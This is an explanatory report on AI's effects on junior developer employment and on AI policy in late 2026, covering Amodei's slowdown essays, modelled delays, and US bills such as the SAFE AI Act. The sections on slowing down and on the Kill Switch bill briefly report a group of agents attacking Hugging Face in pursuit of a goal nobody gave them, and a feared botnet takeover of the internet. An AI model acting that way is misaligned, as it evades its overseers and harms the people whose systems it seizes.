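The wider economy shows little sign of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses, and US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). A third of the organisations surveyed for the AI Index expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, and in nearly every department the expected cuts were larger than those already made.

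Unemployment can stay low even when beginners are in real trouble, because there are so few of them. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4% of employment in the payroll sample (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Even if all of them worked in exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall would be only 1.4% of total employment. Many of those affected would also find other work or stay in education, so they would not count as unemployed.

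### Interest rates, overhiring and tax

Several other things changed in 2022. The US central bank began raising interest rates quickly, which made companies more cautious about investing. Technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, started to cut back. A change in tax law also made developers more expensive.

Interest rates explain a general fall in hiring better than a fall concentrated among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks to each company, and the gap between these workers and others remained. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they conclude that rates are not a good explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Hiring of beginners could still be more sensitive to rates than hiring of experienced workers, because a company pays to train beginners now and benefits later. But this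 sensitivity should also have hurt beginners in jobs that AI affects less.

Overhiring fits the timing well. A count that starts at the peak of a hiring boom will show a steep fall even if AI has no effect. The gap persisted when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because banks and retailers also hired many developers during the boom.

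The tax change took effect in 2022 and made companies spread the cost of developing software over five years instead of deducting it at once. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on American developers could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 despite having made no profit. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the US. If the tax change had been the main cause, the gap should then have started to close, but it was wider by June 2026. The tax change also can't explain why young people lost ground in customer service, another exposed occupation that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) mentions.

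The timing also counts against AI as an explanation, because in late 2022 ChatGPT had only just appeared and no tool could yet take over a junior developer's tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in the study's summary that some of the trends began before generative AI, that the pattern weakens when they control for education, and that it is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They present their results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

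The end of the hiring boom therefore probably explains more of the early fall than AI does. AI better explains why the gap kept growing in 2025 and 2026, when agents had become useful and the other pressures were no longer new. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK. Nobody has yet separated the causes well enough to quantify AI's share.

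### Who will review the code later?

Beginners may be more exposed because most of what a graduate brings to a first job is knowledge people can learn from books, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest AI replaces. Experienced developers also know which shortcuts caused trouble in the past and which customers will complain. They learned this largely by doing the simple tasks that companies now give to agents.

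The consequences of hiring fewer beginners would take years to appear. Suppose a company has 100 developers experienced enough to review agents' work, 5% of them leave each year, and a beginner needs five years to become one of them. If the company now hires 20% fewer beginners, it will still have 100 reviewers in five years, but only 92 ten years after that. The drop is modest, but the company may by then have several times as much code to review, and if it then hires more beginners, the first of them will take another five years to become reviewers.

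Developers who do get hired may also learn less on the job. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior developers did tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write everything. The trial measured learning over about an hour, and there is little direct evidence on how much skill developers lose over years of working with agents.

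Improta and colleagues also warn that developers learned to review code by looking for the mistakes people make, while AI makes partly different ones, such as calling functions that don't exist. More experience of human code may not help much with the unfamiliar ones, and beginners who have worked with agents from the start could be better at spotting them.

None of this would matter much if agents soon reviewed code better than people do, but in early 2026 they still did only a small part of the reviewing at Chen and Stratton's companies. A company that stops training reviewers is relying on agents to take over the rest before its experienced staff retire. At the current rate of progress, that may be reasonable for ordinary bugs. It is riskier for security, where agents still copy flaws they can recognise, and for decisions that depend on what the company wants.

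### Whether cheaper software creates enough work

The usual reply is that people will want more software as it gets cheaper, but developer employment will rise only if demand grows faster than productivity. Suppose agents let each developer produce twice as much and the price of software halves. If customers then want 2.5 times as much software, employment rises by 25%. If they want only 1.5 times as much, it falls by 25%. So far, the studies of GitHub and of software companies have found far more code but not much more finished software, so they give no sign of a boom in demand. But these studies don't measure demand that companies can't yet meet because reviewing and testing take so long.

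New work may also go to different people. IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, cites US figures showing that employment of "programmers", who mostly write code to others' designs, fell by 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, while that of "software developers", whose jobs include more design, fell by 0.3%. IntuitionLabs regards AI as one of several causes. The pattern fits Wladawsky-Berger's account, in which entry-level employment fell where AI mostly automates work and grew where it mostly helps people do it. That account is a second-hand summary and can't show whether beginners can move from the first kind of job to the second.

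Security is one field with plenty of work left to do. At least 28,000 of the possible vulnerabilities Claude has found have had no outside review and haven't reached a maintainer. Someone has to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and help write a patch that breaks nothing else. Schneier and Raghavan expect continuous testing and repair of this kind to become a standard part of software development. Reproducing a reported flaw under supervision would also teach a beginner much of what a reviewer needs to know. But the volunteers who maintain open-source projects have little time to supervise anyone, so the companies that depend on their software would have to pay for the training.

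## Whether law and voluntary slowdowns can act in time

It would take a law to make every company that depends on open-source software pay for repairs and training. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

### Eighteen months of progress

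The strictest of the main AI bills in the US Congress is a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The table shows how much the best time horizon would grow in those 18 months if it starts at 40 hours, a working week.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Horizon at the end |
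|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 times | About 6 working weeks |
| 3.6 months | 32 times | About 32 working weeks |

Models also improve while Congress debates. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, dates from 23 July 2026. At the faster rate, time horizons would have grown 2.3-fold between then and early December. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace human AI researchers before then, in 2027.

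A 32-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't imply a 32-fold increase in danger. For example, a model that can rebuild a payroll system, which would take a person many months, is not 32 times as likely to help someone make a biological weapon as a model that can manage a week's work. That danger also depends on what the model knows about biology, who can use it and how good its safeguards are. Longer horizons barely matter for some harmful tasks, such as writing a fraudulent email, because those tasks are so short.

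A duty to test every new model applies to weak and strong models alike, so a law that imposes one does not go out of date each time the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. It matters more whether the duty takes effect before the capability it is meant for arrives. Governments can sometimes act very quickly. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The SAFE AI Act would also allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Writing standards and building a regulator that can test models take much longer.

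### Amodei's case for slowing down

Because laws take time, Amodei wants AI companies to start slowing down before anyone forces them to. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face showed how a group of agents can pursue a goal nobody gave them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that is no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

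Amodei thinks the pause people called for in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Researchers can now study such behavior in real systems. He writes that with an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

He proposes that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. The agreement among companies needs government help because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back.

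On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. To limit how fast AI improves AI, companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop later ones.

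Anthropic had already invited evaluators in. It has now delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It is also holding back the general release of some newer models until its misuse filters improve.

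### Who agreed and who refused

Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the September essay within days. Many of their employees were among the 1,224 people at frontier AI companies who had signed an open letter in July, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so their signatures are evidence that they worry about what is coming, but not that they agree on what to do now.

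President Trump rejected the idea. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

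Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar's response to the second essay: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

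Despite his objections, Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of the leading companies in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety audits. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Audits may find dangerous practices, but the accord does not commit anyone to slow down.

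### Why six weeks bought two or three days

Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, starting pretraining six weeks late delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The delay is so short because Anthropic's researchers keep working with their existing models, and the training run can use everything they learn before it starts. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would make research 6% faster than the old one does. If the researchers use the old one for another 42 days, they lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress.

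Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both he and Lifland, with his figure of two or three days, can be right, since Anthropic may give up a good part of its lead without much changing the date at which AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic also wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and if it succeeds, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it didn't postpone that date.

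A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model, and each delayed model delays the next. The next table gives the modelled delays. The figures for AI research and white-collar work come from Lifland, and those for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Wait before using each new model for capability research | AI able to do all AI research | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
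|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two sets of figures aren't independent evidence. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to qualify.

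None of these waits comes near the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because a cap slows the research itself. A rough estimate from Greenblatt's formula, which gives research compute an exponent of 0.45, is that halving the compute would slow software progress by 27%. After three years, a company would be almost ten months behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay would be longer if the estimate included the feedback from better AI to faster research.

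### Rivals at home and in China

Competition still discourages companies from being the first to slow down. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A law would remove much of this pressure by binding all American companies at once, but it would not bind Chinese ones.

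ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most detailed reply to the worry about China. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, reuse methods that American companies have already proved, and benefit from leaked ideas. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

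This makes a slowdown of some months look feasible. It does little to support the slowdown of many years that the AI Futures Project thinks is necessary, which is why that group wants a deal with China.

Amodei wants the US to slow down while holding China back by restricting its access to chips, and these two goals are in tension. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* examines this approach using a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear. If the model is right, sharing evidence of incidents with Beijing could do more to bring about an agreement than export controls. The two governments have made a small start with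 a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Whether Anthropic means it

Sceptics noted that Amodei published his second essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can check when it begins. The company had also listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus, and only later presented it as leadership on safety. Its new products came out on schedule, and the share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

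In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the suggestion was "a genuine call to slow down".

Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's embedded staff could establish the dates if Anthropic let them publish what they find. The 14-day rule is harder to check because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

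Anthropic's requests to lawmakers are better evidence of its intentions than a delay it can end at any time. CNA reports that in October its representatives were showing members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

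By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him writing that a federal law should primarily set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. Either Anthropic changed its position within six weeks or it says different things in public and in private. If it lobbies for a bill with his five elements, including the waiting period, the charge of self-interest will be much weaker, because the bill would slow Anthropic too.

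### What the law requires now

No major jurisdiction limits how fast a company may automate its own research. The rules in force mostly require companies to assess risks, write them down and report accidents.

| Law | When it applies | What it means for AI research inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Companies must assess and reduce severe risks, secure their models and report serious incidents, but a model they use only internally may fall outside the rules |
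| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| China's rules on generative AI | Since August 2023 | They cover services offered to the public and exempt research that offers none |

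The EU has delayed other parts of its Act. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028. These delays hardly affect automated research, which falls under the rules for general-purpose models, if it falls under any. Those rules apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so a company could use a model for months to build its successor before the Act clearly applied.

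California's SB 53 comes closest to covering the problem, because it mentions internal use. But the summaries it requires go to a state office, not the public, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Each company also writes the framework it must follow. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with the law that is separate from the policy it uses, so the state may enforce the less important one.

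China may go further. Its economic planning agency said in November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). These standards could apply to a model before its release. The agency has not said whether they would restrict using AI to develop AI.

### The bills in Congress

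Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, any of which would be the first US federal law on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
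| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards before release or internal use | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of AI | The government could set them | None | None |
| Support in early December 2026 | Discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Led by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, without the original Republican co-sponsor |

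*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Of the three, only this Act deals directly with AI that improves itself. Under it, the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

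A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would work faster but leave much of the problem unaddressed. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, with rules due 90 days after it passed. Even at the faster doubling time, horizons would grow only 1.8-fold in those 90 days. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

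Congress has moved slowly. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft from June, which was split into 11 bills because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight committees. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes the act's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, as calling this "a frustratingly slow process".

The November elections improved the bills' chances. From January, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 House members, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Trump has opposed anything that might hold the industry back, and to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each house, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and around 30 in the House. A bill that Trump is willing to sign therefore has the best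 chance of taking effect soon, but it may well be weaker. Lau and colleagues think the states could act before Congress does.

### Making the pace of research public

A transparency law would be easier to pass than a limit on the speed of AI development, and would be useful even if fears about self-improving AI turned out to be exaggerated. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. Even so, its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) puts transparency first among its policy areas, because outsiders can't see how far companies have automated their research.

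METR's study of Anthropic suggests three figures that companies should report every quarter: how fast their capability scores are growing, how fast their research compute is growing, and how much of their research AI leads. If all companies calculated these figures the same way, outsiders could see whether Anthropic's acceleration is unusual.

Publication alone would not stop a company from carrying on after it reported alarming figures. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group ARI and other organisations argue that transparency will keep falling short without binding standards (ARI, 2026). But legislators can't write a sensible limit on the pace of research until someone has measured that pace consistently, so reporting is worth starting first.

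### Rules that start when a capability arrives

A law can tie its duties to what AI can do instead of to a date, so that they start early if progress is fast and companies are spared the expense if it stalls. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend this approach for slowing AI, if that becomes necessary. The government would first define the level of automated research that poses severe risks. Companies that passed it would then have incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI more widely.

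The SAFE AI Act could combine both methods by starting its main duties after 18 months or when a company's research reaches a stated pace, whichever comes first. Congress would then do the slow work of debating and drafting before the capability arrived.

Such a rule needs a measurement that people trust, but the measurements so far are rough, so legislators have to choose whether to risk acting too early or too late. Suppose the duties began when a company improved its models at twice the old pace. METR's index for Anthropic showed 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A regulator that acted once the upper end of the interval passed two would already have acted. One that waited for the lower end to pass two would not act until the central estimate reached about 2.5, assuming the interval stayed proportionally as wide.

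METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, long enough for time horizons to grow about 1.6-fold at the latest rate. A trigger would need permanent evaluators whose access the company can't withdraw. Companies would have reasons to make the figures look low, and could do so, for instance, by having a person sign off on AI-led work.

Checking another country's compliance is harder still. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because nobody could detect them reliably from a distance. From outside, a data centre training its successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. This is a strong objection to a treaty that relies on satellites, but a much weaker one to a national law that puts inspectors inside the companies.

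Someone must also have the power to act on the result. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary decide, which is faster but has fewer checks against misuse. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls either way because the science of assessing these risks is immature, but would still prefer that the government make them, not the companies.

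An official with the power to stop a model may decide not to. In thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz criticised the original FRONTIER Act because it gave enforcement to a single under secretary and permanently barred the states from stepping in. If that official chose not to act, nobody else could enforce the rules. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in force, so California could still enforce its own if the federal government did nothing.
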